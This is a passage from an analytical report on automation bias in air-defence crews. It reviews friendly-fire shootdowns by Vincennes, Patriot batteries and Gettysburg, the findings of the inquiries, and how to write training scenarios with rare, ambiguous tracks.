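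In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 percent of trials, against 9.0 percent for the public. These percentages include trials in which the advice was correct. For wrong advice alone, the estimates were about 8 and 18 percent after adjustment for differences such as skill at the task. Cadets also showed a simple form of knowing when to trust advice. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when they heard that the adviser had undergone extensive testing as when they heard that testing was still under way, while the public barely distinguished between the two.

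The experiment is less clear on whether the cadets were too suspicious. Kahn and colleagues report that they rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of trials, about the same as the public's 45.1 percent. But only about half of the advice was correct, so that figure would mean the cadets rejected nearly nine in ten correct recommendations. The figure probably includes many trials in which a cadet had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

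The study also cannot show that military training made the difference, because cadets differ from the public in many other ways. They scored 77 percent in the practice rounds, while the public scored 52 percent, barely better than guessing. More importantly, the cadets made their own judgement before they received any advice, whereas a Patriot crew usually sees the label on the scope first. A crew that has not yet formed its own view has less basis for questioning the label.

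### What Patriot soldiers thought

Patriot soldiers have tended to regard automation bias as a problem the Army has dealt with. Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*, interviewed 29 crew members, trainers and evaluators. Each soldier ranked eight problems, described on cards, by how much harm they could do to a mission, with eight points for the most harmful and one for the least.

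Automation bias had a median score of 2 and a mean of 3.0. Only "double-hatting", in which one operator does two jobs at once, had a lower mean. The soldiers were most worried about an incomplete understanding of how the system works, which had a median of 8. They also ranked track identification fairly low, partly because they thought several people and procedures would catch a mistake.

Most of them said they would not simply go along with the system, because the Army had stressed the severe consequences of automation bias in firing decisions throughout their training. Nobody tested this, so they may have been right. But the training they described was close to the instruction that students in the spacecraft experiment received, and most of those students still overlooked the first failure. A soldier can understand how terrible it would be to shoot down a friendly aircraft without knowing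 which missile labels to question.

Warrant officers, the crews' technical specialists, worried more about automation bias than the others. Drzymala and colleagues suspected that people who know the system better see more ways it can mislead them. The most experienced soldiers added that operators can rely on the system too much in matters other than firing, and that training has to keep guarding against complacency. The groups were too small for a statistical comparison, and individual scores for automation bias ranged from one to eight, so the median doesn't show how much the soldiers disagreed.

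The soldiers' greatest worry may be closely connected to one of their smallest. An operator who doesn't know that a maintenance fault can degrade the radar picture has no reason to doubt a label based on that picture. Drzymala and colleagues concluded from the interviews that automation bias can come from a lack of knowledge as well as from a passive attitude. They recommended teaching operators why the system behaves as it does, because existing training and evaluation dealt mainly with how to change its settings.

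Knowledge does not help a crew that has stopped paying attention, and attention is harder to practise. Soldiers need long periods of monitoring to train their vigilance, but they seldom get them before they deploy. Drzymala and colleagues put a typical period of duty in theatre at 12 to 24 hours, longer than the eight-hour shifts in other accounts. The experienced soldiers recognised the risk that operators may rely more on the automation as their attention fades during a long watch. Many soldiers also said they had learned most about the system while deployed, because they finally had the time and the equipment to study it. After several months, a crew may therefore understand the system's labels much better than it did at certification but check them less often.

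## Shootdowns in which the track was not what the crew expected

Four shootdowns by American crews have left enough public evidence to compare what a crew expected with what was in the sky.

| Shootdown | What the crew took the track for | What was there | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| USS *Vincennes*, July 1988 | Iranian F-14 fighter | Iranian airliner | 290 |
| Patriot, March 2003 | Anti-radiation missile | British Tornado | 2 |
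| Patriot, April 2003 | Ballistic missile | US Navy F/A-18 | 1 |
| USS *Gettysburg*, December 2024 | Anti-ship cruise missile | US Navy F/A-18 | 0 |

In the three later cases, the crew mistook an aircraft for a missile and so had little reason to ask whose it was. The *Vincennes* crew knew it was tracking an aircraft but misidentified it.

### An airliner taken for a fighter

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. About seven minutes later, the ship fired two missiles at the airliner. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reported that the crew had mistaken the airliner for an F-14.

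The ship's radar tracked the airliner correctly, and the recorded data show the airliner climbing and sending a civilian IFF reply. But several crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship, and one reported a military reply that they associated with Iranian F-14s. That reply may have been real. The operator had probably left his equipment querying the area around the airport after the airliner had moved on, so a military aircraft on the ground there could have answered.

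Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the Navy's inquiry. The Secretary of Defense approved its findings in August 1988 in a memorandum printed at the front of the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). Fogarty's team concluded that, after the report of a military reply, crew members were convinced that an F-14 was attacking and unconsciously distorted later data to fit the attack they expected. The team called this "scenario fulfillment."

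This is more serious than a shift in the decision criterion. In signal detection theory, a person who expects an attack demands less evidence but still sees the same evidence. On *Vincennes*, the expectation seems to have distorted the reports the captain relied on. Checking more cues would not have protected him much, because someone who already believed the aircraft was an F-14 might misread its height too. The captain would then have heard two apparently separate signs of an attack that both came from one mistaken belief.

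The crew had reasons to expect an attack even without threat-heavy practice. The gunboats were already fighting, and intelligence reports had warned of possible Iranian action around the 4 July holiday. A year earlier, an Iraqi jet had killed 37 sailors aboard another American ship, the frigate *Stark*. Training may have strengthened the expectation, but nobody can tell from this case by how much.

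Gary Klein and others have suggested another possible reason for the reports that the airliner was descending. During the incident, the ships' data network changed the airliner's track number and gave the old number to a distant US Navy aircraft that was descending. A sailor who called up the old number would have correctly read that aircraft's falling altitude instead of the airliner's. If that happened, practice with track numbers that change without warning would have helped more than practice with more airliners.

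In 1988, Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci announced two remedies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. The Navy would modify the devices that displayed critical information on approaching targets, and it would give Aegis operators psychological tests to check that they were ready for combat. The display mattered because operators had to compare successive readings to tell whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Neither change affected the tracks in practice scenarios, though the Navy later began a long programme of research on training. It is unclear whether the crew had ever practised identifying an airliner during a surface battle.

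### Two friendly aircraft taken for missiles

On 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer labelled it an incoming anti-radiation missile. The aircraft did not answer the battery's IFF query. The Patriot crew fired in what it believed was self-defence, and Hawley writes that the rules in force permitted the shot.

The British inquiry listed the crew's lack of practice with false alarms as one of several contributory factors. Others were the broad classification criteria, a probable failure of the Tornado's IFF equipment, and communications equipment that had not yet reached the battery. A crew trained to doubt the missile label could have checked the track's speed and height, but it would have had little chance to compare its picture with anyone else's.

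According to the British inquiry, the crew had about a minute to decide, but *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) puts the decision time at less than 10 seconds. The two accounts may measure from different starting points. A practised operator can look up a track's data and ask the battalion about it within a minute, but a crew with 10 seconds can do little more than carry out a response it has already learned. Better judgement would help in that time only if the crew had begun to watch the track before the label appeared.

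After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had some batteries keep their launchers in standby so that the system could stay in automatic mode without firing until someone had checked the track again. This precaution contributed to the second shootdown, on 2 April.

According to Hawley, the system reported a ballistic missile, and the tactical director at the battalion ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare for an engagement. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot in the rush. The crew needed to understand how launcher readiness and automatic mode worked together, and commanders had introduced this combination only days before.

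Hawley attributes the ballistic missile track to electromagnetic interference with the radar and writes that there was no ballistic missile. In his account, the Patriot missile flew towards the false track's location, switched on its seeker and detected the F/A-18, which happened to be nearby. He doubts that the crew knew for certain that they had engaged an aircraft. But in their report on training missile crews, Hawley and Mares say that the system misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, which suggests that the track came from the aircraft.

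The two versions call for different practice. If the system mislabelled the jet, a crew could have checked whether the track was moving like an aircraft. If the track was false, its data might have looked like a missile's, and the crew would have had to check whether another radar could detect the object. A scenario with only mislabelled friendly jets would prepare a crew for the first problem but not the second.

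Friendly aircraft accounted for two of the 11 Patriot engagements by American units, or 18 percent. The chance that a friendly aircraft would be shot down as it flew past a battery was far lower, because a great many flew past without incident.

### What the Army knew before 2003

Hawley reports that a series of operational tests had already shown that Patriot's engagement logic could misclassify tracks. Software upgrades did not fully correct the problem, and information about it was not included in operator training, tactics or the units' standing procedures. There were also anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft during the 1991 Gulf War.

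The Army assumed that operators would compensate for the known errors, but testers never checked whether they could. Crews went on believing that the system could tell aircraft from missiles.

Hawley and his colleagues later reviewed about 20 years of assessments made under the Army's programme for fitting equipment to the soldiers who use it. Many of the human problems seen in 2003 had begun to appear in earlier tests. Assessors and developers had usually dismissed them as isolated training issues that a school or unit could fix later, but most never received any attention.

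Hawley's testimony deserves some caution because he had warned about Patriot's automation in an unpublished 1992 paper and had an interest in showing he had been right. But he includes his own profession among those who missed the need for greater operator expertise, and says its methods had barely changed as Patriot became more automated.

The Army's own board of inquiry was equally critical. Its reports are classified, but Hawley and Mares quote its complaint that training before deployment emphasised "rote drills" over "the exercise of high-level judgment". The board also judged Patriot too deadly to entrust to crews with such limited training.

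According to Hawley, units treated the air battle much like packing up and moving the equipment, as a sequence to learn and repeat. Evaluators graded crews on whether they performed the sequence satisfactorily. The organisation's culture added pressure to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question. As a result, crews believed they were ready for combat because they were good at routines. Hawley calls this "experiosclerosis", a term borrowed from Klein and a co-author.

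A drill that taught a crew to fire correctly at a track labelled as a missile could not teach it to recognise when the label was wrong. If crews can pass by following the system, such practice can leave them badly prepared even when every scenario includes friendly aircraft. The board's criticism therefore concerned how crews practised at least as much as the mix of tracks they saw.

Hawley writes that the Army also lowered the experience level of its operating crews and gave operators less training after the 1991 war. A soldier with several years at the console might have noticed odd labels during routine traffic, even if no training scenario had included them.

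### Similar errors in the 2006 test

In the 2006 test of PDB-6, the software written after the war, the Army also tried a new Fire Coordination Center at the battalion's command post, modelled loosely on the combat information centre of an Aegis cruiser. If it worked, the decision to fire would move there from the two consoles in the battery's van. The Army wanted the people making that decision to have a fuller picture and still be able to decide in time.

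During the test, simulated friendly-fire incidents and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent", according to Hawley. The system dropped tracks or joined them wrongly, and units lost their network connections. Many of the human errors seen in 2003 recurred, with similar results.

The test unit's trainers had paid too little attention to air battles, set inadequate standards and given crews poor feedback. The test therefore cannot show how well properly prepared soldiers would have handled the new software. The force had just lost two aircrews to this kind of error, yet it still sent a unit into a major test without preparing it adequately.

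The error also persisted after a change in equipment. Even so, the request to release the software to units included little about the human and training problems.

Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes one of the Army's changes, a feature called Weapon Safe that requires operators to consent explicitly before the system engages a track. It has the same effect as leaving launchers in standby, without the risk that an order to ready them will fire a missile. Hawley and his colleagues found that even this feature required new training, because it changed how crews used the system.

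Practice at the units' home bases remained a weak point. Staff at a facility that simulated Patriot's outside command links told the researchers that arriving crews often needed extensive remedial training before they could use its advanced exercises. Crews at the end of the course therefore spent part of their time on a more realistic simulator learning skills they should already have had.

By 2017, the Army had added incidents like those of 2003 to its training, and instructors taught soldiers how to query the system to check its labels. Hawley thought that perhaps the most important change was that the Army accepted that the system can be wrong. But similar incidents still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events departed from the script and operators met unfamiliar situations. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, had recommended after the war that training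 include unbriefed surprises.

### A returning Navy jet taken for a cruise missile

Early on 22 December 2024, local time, the cruiser *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed a jet after its two crew members had ejected. The second passed one or two aircraft lengths behind another jet, which had tried to outrun it. The ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

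The carrier's aircraft had struck Houthi targets in Yemen hours earlier, and the Houthis had responded with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles sooner than *Gettysburg*'s crew had expected. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which describes the Navy's investigation, observers on the ship believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed. The ship's displays labelled the two jets "unknown", and the crew came to believe they were cruise missiles.

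The Washington Times (2025) reports that the crew should have recognised the aircraft as friendly from "multiple data points". But some of the most useful information was missing. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes intermittent IFF faults, including old replies left on the screen, missing Mode 5 replies and replies that were not linked to the correct tracks. Link 16, the network on which aircraft report their own positions, had failed for about three hours that evening. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed, and the airborne early warning aircraft overhead had radar trouble.

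The sailors on duty misjudged what was in the air and also did not know that their IFF equipment was not working. The investigators blamed distractions and the "expectation and false belief" that the IFF and Link 16 were functioning.

The mistake about the equipment changes how strongly a missing reply points to a missile. Suppose that a working IFF set gets no reply from 2 percent of friendly jets, and that a missile never replies. Silence is then 50 times as likely to come from a missile as from a friendly jet. If the equipment fails half the time, about 51 percent of friendly jets will appear silent, and silence will be only about twice as likely to come from a missile. A crew that does not know about the fault will give silence about 25 times the weight it should, even if its reasoning is otherwise perfect.

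A scenario could teach this by having the IFF equipment fail unannounced while friendly jets return during an attack. The published findings do not record whether *Gettysburg*'s crew had practised such a case. They are mainly about how little the ship had trained with the rest of the group.

According to TWZ, *Gettysburg* operated with the carrier strike group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown. The cruiser had returned to the Red Sea three days before the incident and took no part in planning the strikes, even though it commanded the group's air defences. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) adds that the group had fewer training opportunities than expected before it deployed, and that this hurt cooperation between the cruiser and the carrier's aircraft.

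One official told the investigators that he would have liked a joint exercise longer than two days. He said the group had worked down a list of events and, when something failed, had no time to stop and try it another way. Air Force Times quotes him as saying, "We never really got a chance to learn from the integration". His complaint resembles the one about the Patriot unit in 2006, which had also completed its events without learning what they were meant to teach.

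The investigators concluded that people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown, so poor equipment and little joint practice do not fully explain the decision. Those people failed to give "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a colleague or superior is making a mistake, although the investigators noted that sailors had trained and qualified in it. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) names the lack of this backup as a contributing cause, along with too little integrated training and poor cohesion.

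The response to the first launch supports this criticism. An aircrew called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us", and word of possible friendly fire began to spread. *Gettysburg* fired its second missile about a minute after the first, and the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. A team that practises the steps leading to an engagement may seldom practise stopping one, especially when the evidence of a mistake comes from outside its own display.

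The Navy has since started 15 training initiatives, according to an officer quoted by TWZ, and has spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in the Aegis system. It also found that the problem connecting IFF with other equipment was not confined to cruisers. Nobody has yet published results showing whether the retraining makes crews better at recognising returning aircraft.

### What shootdowns cannot show about training

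Most of these cases involved weak training, but that is not enough to conclude that it caused the shootdowns. Other crews with the same training may have seen equally confusing tracks and held fire, and because nobody investigates an uneventful watch, their training never received the same scrutiny.

Suppose that nine in ten crews have practised mainly against heavy attacks, and that this practice has no effect on friendly fire. In four shootdowns by separate, randomly chosen crews, the chance that all four crews had practised this way would be about 66 percent (0.9 to the fourth power). Finding this practice in all four cases would therefore be only weak evidence that it contributes to friendly fire. To learn more, investigators would need to know how often crews with different training met similar tracks and what they did.

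The Red Sea operations allow an incomplete comparison between ships. More than 30 American surface ships took part, and the IFF problem affected ships of several types. Most of those ships did not shoot down a friendly jet, so the fault alone does not explain why *Gettysburg* fired. Its short time with the strike group might explain it, but the Navy has not published how long each of the other ships trained with theirs or how many returning aircraft their displays showed as unknown.

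Near misses would help fill this gap, but only if crews notice and report them. A battery that holds fire on a friendly jet labelled as a missile may never learn how close it came to a mistake, and the jet's pilot may not know either. Recorded data from ordinary watches could reveal some of these events, including ones in which the crew did not recognise the error but was too slow to fire.

Investigators also know the outcome, so they can pick out the climbing height or the one friendly reply that turned out to matter. The crew saw it among dozens of other readings. Hawley made this objection to the Army board's finding that the crew had enough evidence to stop the F/A-18 engagement after launch. A fairer test would mix the same recorded display, without the outcome, with displays of real missiles and show them to crews that did not know the case.

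The question an inquiry is given can also shape its answer. When Major General Vane asked Hawley's team to study the Patriot shootdowns, he already believed that human performance had contributed to them, and he wanted to know how the force had reached the point where such incidents were almost inevitable. Hawley says his team therefore drew up a broad account of causes instead of dissecting the crews' actions, which the other inquiries had already done. That account reasonably answers Vane's question, but it cannot establish how much each cause contributed.

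Despite these limits, the cases prove that certain errors can happen outside a laboratory, including a false track, a mislabelled aircraft and a mistaken belief that IFF is working. A scenario author can include these errors without knowing how often they occur. The cases are much less useful for deciding how often to include each one, or for predicting how many shootdowns better practice would prevent.

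### How inquiries divided responsibility

After the *Vincennes* shootdown, senior officials largely excused the crew. Carlucci and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that negligence had not caused the mistakes and that Iran bore heavy responsibility. The Los Angeles Times reported the view that the captain, given what he had been told, "did what his nation expected of him". Carlucci withdrew a proposed letter of censure for an officer whom investigators had faulted for not adequately verifying information he passed to the captain. In August 1988, the White House called the accident ultimately a result of the war between Iran and Iraq (Reagan Library, 1988).

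This treatment spared both the individuals and their trainers from blame. If stress and the wider war explain a mistake, there is less pressure to ask whether training had prepared the crew for the stress of that war. The announced plan to test operators psychologically implied that readiness is partly a personal quality, which an organisation can select for. The Navy later took a broader view in its work on training.

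The Army board was more critical of both the training and the crew. It condemned the standard of training and recommended a general officer's reprimand for the tactical director who had not stopped the engagement of the F/A-18. Hawley thought the reprimand unwarranted because the crews in both shootdowns had done what their training and commanders had taught them to do. He traced their errors to earlier decisions by designers, testers, trainers and commanders.

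His argument has a difficulty, since almost any soldier's mistake can be traced to someone else's decision. An officer who knows that a track is doubtful and fires carelessly should not escape responsibility because the training course was poor. But in the F/A-18 case, the director gave an order that had a different effect in the system from the one he or she intended. A reprimand might make the next director more careful without making the effect of the order any clearer.

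The *Gettysburg* investigation placed more responsibility on the captain. It concluded that his decision to fire was wrong given all the information available to him, and that he could have understood and reduced the risks from faulty equipment and poorly prepared sailors. It also found that action at several other levels could have prevented the shootdown. Task & Purpose reports that the investigators thought the admiral commanding the strike group should have stopped the second launch.

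Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded US naval forces in Europe and Africa, accepted part of the blame, writing that he had failed to assess the total risk from the group's equipment and its proficiency in combat. Few other senior commanders have publicly connected a shootdown to their own judgement of whether a force was ready.

The consequences are less clear. Air Force Times reports that the Navy relieved the captain of his post in January 2025. The Washington Times describes his departure as the end of a standard two-year tour and notes that the investigation does not record whether he was removed for cause. The Navy blacked out the names and any punishments in the published report. Aircrew had already complained that nobody seemed accountable and that nothing was being done to prevent another incident, and some of their accounts had reached social media.

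The January 2023 version of US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires the armed services to establish training, procedures and doctrine for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and to review them periodically. Operators and commanders must understand how a system's autonomy works, and its capabilities and limits in realistic operational conditions. The directive also requires designs that allow appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force.

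A crew that had never learned that Patriot could mistake an aircraft for a missile would not meet this standard. But the directive does not specify the hours of training, the mix of tracks or a test that crews must pass on doubtful tracks, so each service has to decide what counts as understanding and as realistic conditions. Hawley complained in 2017 that air defence had operated for roughly 20 years under a similar demand for "positive human control", which nobody had clearly defined. He wrote that officials confidently declared they had met it, even when that meant little more than "having a warm body at the system's control station".

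## Writing scenarios for rare and ambiguous events

In 2004, the Defense Science Board recommended that the Army upgrade Patriot's training and simulations so that crews could practise on "confusing and complex scenarios that contain unbriefed surprises". An unbriefed surprise is an event that an instructor adds to a practice battle without warning the crew. The full report is classified, but Hawley and Mares quote this passage. The passage does not specify how often surprises should occur or how evaluators should judge a crew's response, so scenario writers have to decide both.

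According to the Defense Science Board's public summary (2005), Patriot units engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles over 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. About 60 Patriot units were in the field, and the board estimated that they had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft. Even a very unlikely failure could therefore be expected to happen somewhere in the force, although a single crew might serve for years without seeing one.

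### Why crews cannot wait for rare events

Suppose that a certain kind of misleading track turns up once in every 1,000 tracks, and that practice scenarios copy this rate faithfully. The chance that a crew meets at least one in n tracks is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^n

This reaches 95 percent at about 3,000 tracks. If each practice battle contains 40 tracks, the crew needs 75 battles, or about nine months of practice at two battles a week. More than half of the soldiers surveyed at Fort Bragg had not been in their jobs that long.

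A crew is unlikely to learn enough from meeting a misleading track once. To have a 95 percent chance of meeting at least three, it needs to see about 6,300 tracks, or 157 battles. If there are nine kinds of misleading track, each as rare as the first, the crew needs about 130 battles to have a 95 percent chance of meeting every kind at least once. A crew may also meet such a track without noticing anything wrong, and then it learns nothing unless somebody who knows the truth explains it afterwards.

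Scenario authors therefore have to add rare events deliberately. Including one in every battle of 40 tracks gives the crew 75 examples in a period when they would probably have seen a few at most by chance, but it also makes the event 25 times as common as it is in reality.

### The cost of too many surprises

A crew that often sees friendly jets labelled as missiles may start to hesitate when a missile is real. Hawley and Mares write that operators have to find a line between "blind faith in the system and wholesale mistrust", and frequent surprises of this kind push them towards mistrust.

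Hesitation does the most harm in a large attack. According to Graves and colleagues, a shorter-range ballistic missile may be in the air for only about 160 seconds. If ten are launched together and a crew spends 20 seconds checking each missile label, one after another, it will need 200 seconds, which is longer than the whole flight.

However, a rate that is wrong for tracks in general can be about right for the tracks the crew must decide on. Suppose a practice battle contains ten missiles, 29 ordinary friendly aircraft and one friendly jet that the system labels as a missile. Ten of the 11 missile labels are right, or 91 percent, which matches the earlier example in which 1,000 friendly aircraft flew past for every ten missiles. If the scenario author cuts the missiles to two and keeps the mislabelled jet, only 67 percent of missile labels are right, and a crew used to that figure could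 be dangerously slow in a raid. The author should therefore count the wrong missile labels as well as the odd tracks.

The simplest remedy is to tell crews the true rates. An instructor might explain that one track in 40 will mislead them this week, but they should expect about one in 1,000 on deployment. Hawley and colleagues want developers and users to be "brutally honest regarding automation reliability", which would include giving crews such figures. But the Army may not know the true rate for every kind of error. Also, in the virtual rescue experiment, one accurate sentence did not undo the effect of recent practice.

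Instructors could also separate drills on rare events from representative watches. Crews would know that misleading tracks were common in the drills, while the watches would present hours of ordinary traffic with errors at their natural rate. If an event occurs with one in 1,000 aircraft, an eight-hour watch with 40 aircraft an hour would have about a 27 percent chance of including at least one.

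The watches could not restore the true average, because each planted event would need about 24 hours of ordinary traffic to balance it. The method works only if crews keep one set of expectations for drills and another for watches. The search experiments described earlier give some reason to doubt that they would, since expectations spread between tasks when the items looked alike, and the symbols on the scope are the same in drills and watches. Still, long watches would let crews practise noticing something odd when they had no reason to expect it, which they cannot do in a short drill.

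A third precaution is to make some surprises real threats. If every strange track in training is friendly, a crew can pass by holding fire on anything strange. To make the crew examine the track, a scenario author can write each event in two versions, one with a friendly aircraft and the other with a missile or hostile aircraft, and leave enough differences in the data for a careful crew to tell them apart.

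Paired events also let evaluators measure missed threats and false alarms separately, though only roughly. If a crew correctly engages eight of ten real threats, its true rate could plausibly be between about 44 and 97 percent. Evaluators would need to combine results from many sessions before concluding that one crew was better than another.

A crew that always gets one surprise per battle will search for it and relax once it has found it. A scenario writer could instead draw the number of surprises at random, with an average of one. Under a Poisson distribution, which describes independent events, about 37 percent of battles would contain no surprise, 37 percent would contain one and 26 percent would contain more. Finding one would then give the crew no clue about whether another was coming.

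### From task analysis to feedback

Hawley and Mares recommend a training cycle that starts with analysing the job. Training staff list the skills it requires, including mental ones, turn them into learning objectives, and then write events that require the crew to use those skills. Next they define measures, which let an evaluator determine whether the crew did something, and standards, which specify how well the crew had to do it. After the battle, the evaluator works out why the crew fell short and discusses the reasons with the crew, which then practises the weak parts again.

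Problems with scenarios for rare events start in the task analysis. According to an earlier Defense Science Board report cited by Hawley and colleagues, the Army rarely did this analysis properly. The report called the failure an "original sin" that kept harming training for as long as a system was in service. Analysts are tempted to update the task list from an older system or mission. The updated list will include launching a missile, but may leave out noticing that the track has changed identity since the order to fire.

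An air battle is also harder to describe as a list of tasks than setting up a radar is. Radar setup follows a fixed order, so an evaluator can count errors and time the steps. In an air battle, two crews can take different steps and both reach a good decision. If the standard prescribes one sequence, the evaluator will mark down a crew that found another sound way to check a track. Hawley and colleagues therefore want standards for the whole job, or large parts of it, because a trainee could meet every individual task standard and still not know how to fight the battle.

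They also distinguish deliberate practice, in which an expert watches closely and corrects the trainee, from free play. Much of the unit training they observed was closer to free play, with crews working through scenarios without close supervision. Ambiguous events are nearly useless in such training because crews can't judge their own decisions. They can usually see that they were right to shoot down a missile, but after holding fire on a doubtful track, they can't know whether they judged well or were lucky until someone tells them what the track was.

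Hawley and Mares want crews to master ordinary battles before they meet surprises. They cite the psychologist Donald Norman's estimate that an entry-level expert needs at least 5,000 hours of practice. The American battalion allowed 270 days for its highest certification, which would give 2,160 hours at eight hours of practice every day.

The 5,000-hour figure is a rule of thumb, but if trainers save all surprises for experts, many soldiers will change jobs before they meet any. A crew that can handle a simple attack could start with one doubtful track in an otherwise quiet sky, with time to look up the data and discuss them. Klein and a co-author, cited by Hawley and colleagues, criticised training that moved carefully from easy to hard while protecting trainees from mistakes, because people learn quickly from failure.

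### Nine situations that require a decision

To find events for their desktop trainer, Graves and colleagues asked 26 experts at the Air Defense School which situations forced a crew to think instead of following a procedure. Some situations came from only one person, but the researchers checked with others that they were plausible. The final list had nine situations.

| Situation | Example |
|---|---|
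| Judging how a fault affects the mission | The system is damaged but can still fire |
| Setting priorities for reloading and repair | Launchers need attention during a battle |
| Reacting to the launch of an anti-radiation missile | Other aircraft screen the one that launches it, or the system mislabels a track |
| Engaging a track on orders | Friendly and enemy tracks merge, or a threat flies along a friendly corridor |
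| Clarifying a wrong or doubtful label | A "ballistic missile" moves too slowly, or the track's data are bad |
| Engaging a cruise missile | The missile starts high, then descends out of radar coverage |
| Engaging massed aircraft | Several aircraft emerge from what looked like one track |
| Countering a swarm or a massed attack on air defences | Many anti-radiation missiles arrive at once |
| Engaging several kinds of ballistic missile | Aircraft and anti-radiation missiles attack at the same time |

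Only the third, fourth and fifth clearly involve a risk of shooting down a friendly aircraft. Most of the others concern heavy attacks or equipment. A scenario writer who gave all nine equal space would still produce a mix made up mostly of threats, though with more decisions than Graves and colleagues saw in certification battles.

### A scenario in which two tracks merge

The fourth situation can illustrate the training cycle. The skill is continuing to identify a track correctly when the display no longer shows its identity reliably, and the objective is to engage the right aircraft in time after two tracks have merged. The figures below are invented.

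A battery beside a port watches ordinary traffic for 11 minutes. A hostile aircraft then approaches at 250 metres per second, and the battalion orders the crew to engage it as track 14. Before the crew can fire, a friendly fighter chasing the aircraft comes so close that the scope shows only one track. Twenty seconds later, 45 kilometres from the port, the track splits in two. The software has kept the number 14 for the friendly fighter and given the hostile aircraft a new one, so the order now refers to the wrong aircraft.

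The hostile aircraft will reach its weapon release point, 20 kilometres from the port, in 100 seconds. A Patriot missile that averages 1,000 metres per second needs 20 seconds to fly that far, so the crew has to fire within 80 seconds of the split. The friendly fighter's faulty transponder answers only half of all queries. One unanswered query is therefore weak evidence that an aircraft is hostile, but the friendly fighter would miss three in a row only one time in eight if the failures are independent.

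A crew can solve the problem by comparing each aircraft's speed and height with the values from before the merger, querying both tracks several times, or asking the battalion to confirm the target by position instead of by number. The evaluator records whether the crew re-established which aircraft was which, by any sound method, before it fired. To meet the standard, the crew has to engage the hostile aircraft within 80 seconds without firing on the fighter.

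In a second version, the software keeps the numbers correct. A crew that learned from the first version never to fire after a merger will let the hostile aircraft through. In a third version, the hostile aircraft turns away and only the fighter continues towards the port, so the right choice is to hold fire.

In the review, the instructor can replay the merger and ask each crew member which aircraft they thought was track 14, before showing the true positions. Asking matters because a crew can fire at the right aircraft for a bad reason. Graves and colleagues built a similar check into their trainer. Users chose an action and then identified the factors that had most influenced them, and the program compared both answers with those of an expert panel.

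Whether a unit could run this scenario depends on its simulator. If the simulator feeds finished tracks to the display, someone would have to script the merger, the split and the exchange of numbers by hand.

### When a surprise stops being one

Once a crew has fought the merger scenario about three times, which Hawley and Mares consider the limit, an author could change the direction and timing of the tracks to make it look new. But the crew would still check the track numbers as soon as two symbols approached each other anywhere on the scope. This habit is useful, but the event has become a drill, which is the process Rasmussen warned about.

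Hawley and Mares argue that scenario writers should treat the errors of 2003 as examples of a class of anomalies. In the merger scenario, the class might be information that stays on the screen after it has stopped being true. That class also includes an old IFF reply left beside a track, as happened on *Gettysburg*, and an order to engage that arrives after the target has turned away and a friendly aircraft has taken its place. These events look different on the scope, so a crew cannot recognise them by appearance and has to check how recent each piece of information is and what it refers to.

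Hawley and Mares cite the safety researcher Sidney Dekker's warning that training built around problems is not a complete remedy if trainees assume the few cases they have seen represent everything they will meet. Even if the examples are well chosen, a crew that has mastered misclassified jets, merged tracks and silent transponders may feel ready for any surprise and look less closely at a fourth kind of error.

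The two warnings partly conflict. Scenario writers need recognisable examples to teach a class of errors, but the more clearly they teach it, the more complete it may seem. One response is to end each review by asking the crew to invent another event of the same kind. This fits the advice of Klein and his co-author that crews should rehearse familiar failures and try to imagine new ones. Another is to reserve some events for tests. If a crew handles the practised events well and the reserved ones badly, it has probably learned the examples without learning the class.

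A surprise event is hard to keep secret when several crews in a battalion practise on the same scenario, because the first crew may well tell the next. Trainers can reduce the problem by giving crews different events from the same class, or by running the same battle for all of them at once, as the certification team does.

### Varying scenarios by software

The simplest way to vary an event is to have software draw its details at random. With five routes, four heights, three conditions of the IFF equipment and two true identities, a program can produce 120 versions of one event. But if the route and height do not change how the crew should judge the track, those versions contain only six different problems. The other versions mainly stop crews from memorising where and when the track will appear.

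More ambitious software would change the simulated battle in response to the crew. Cooley and Oswalt (2021), in *Operationalizing Artificial Intelligence in Simulation Based Training*, propose a system that measures trainees as they work, gives them more of the tasks they do badly and removes some of those they do well. One of their examples is a driving simulator, where a trainee who keeps stopping correctly at intersections meets fewer of them. The other is the three operators in a Patriot control station.

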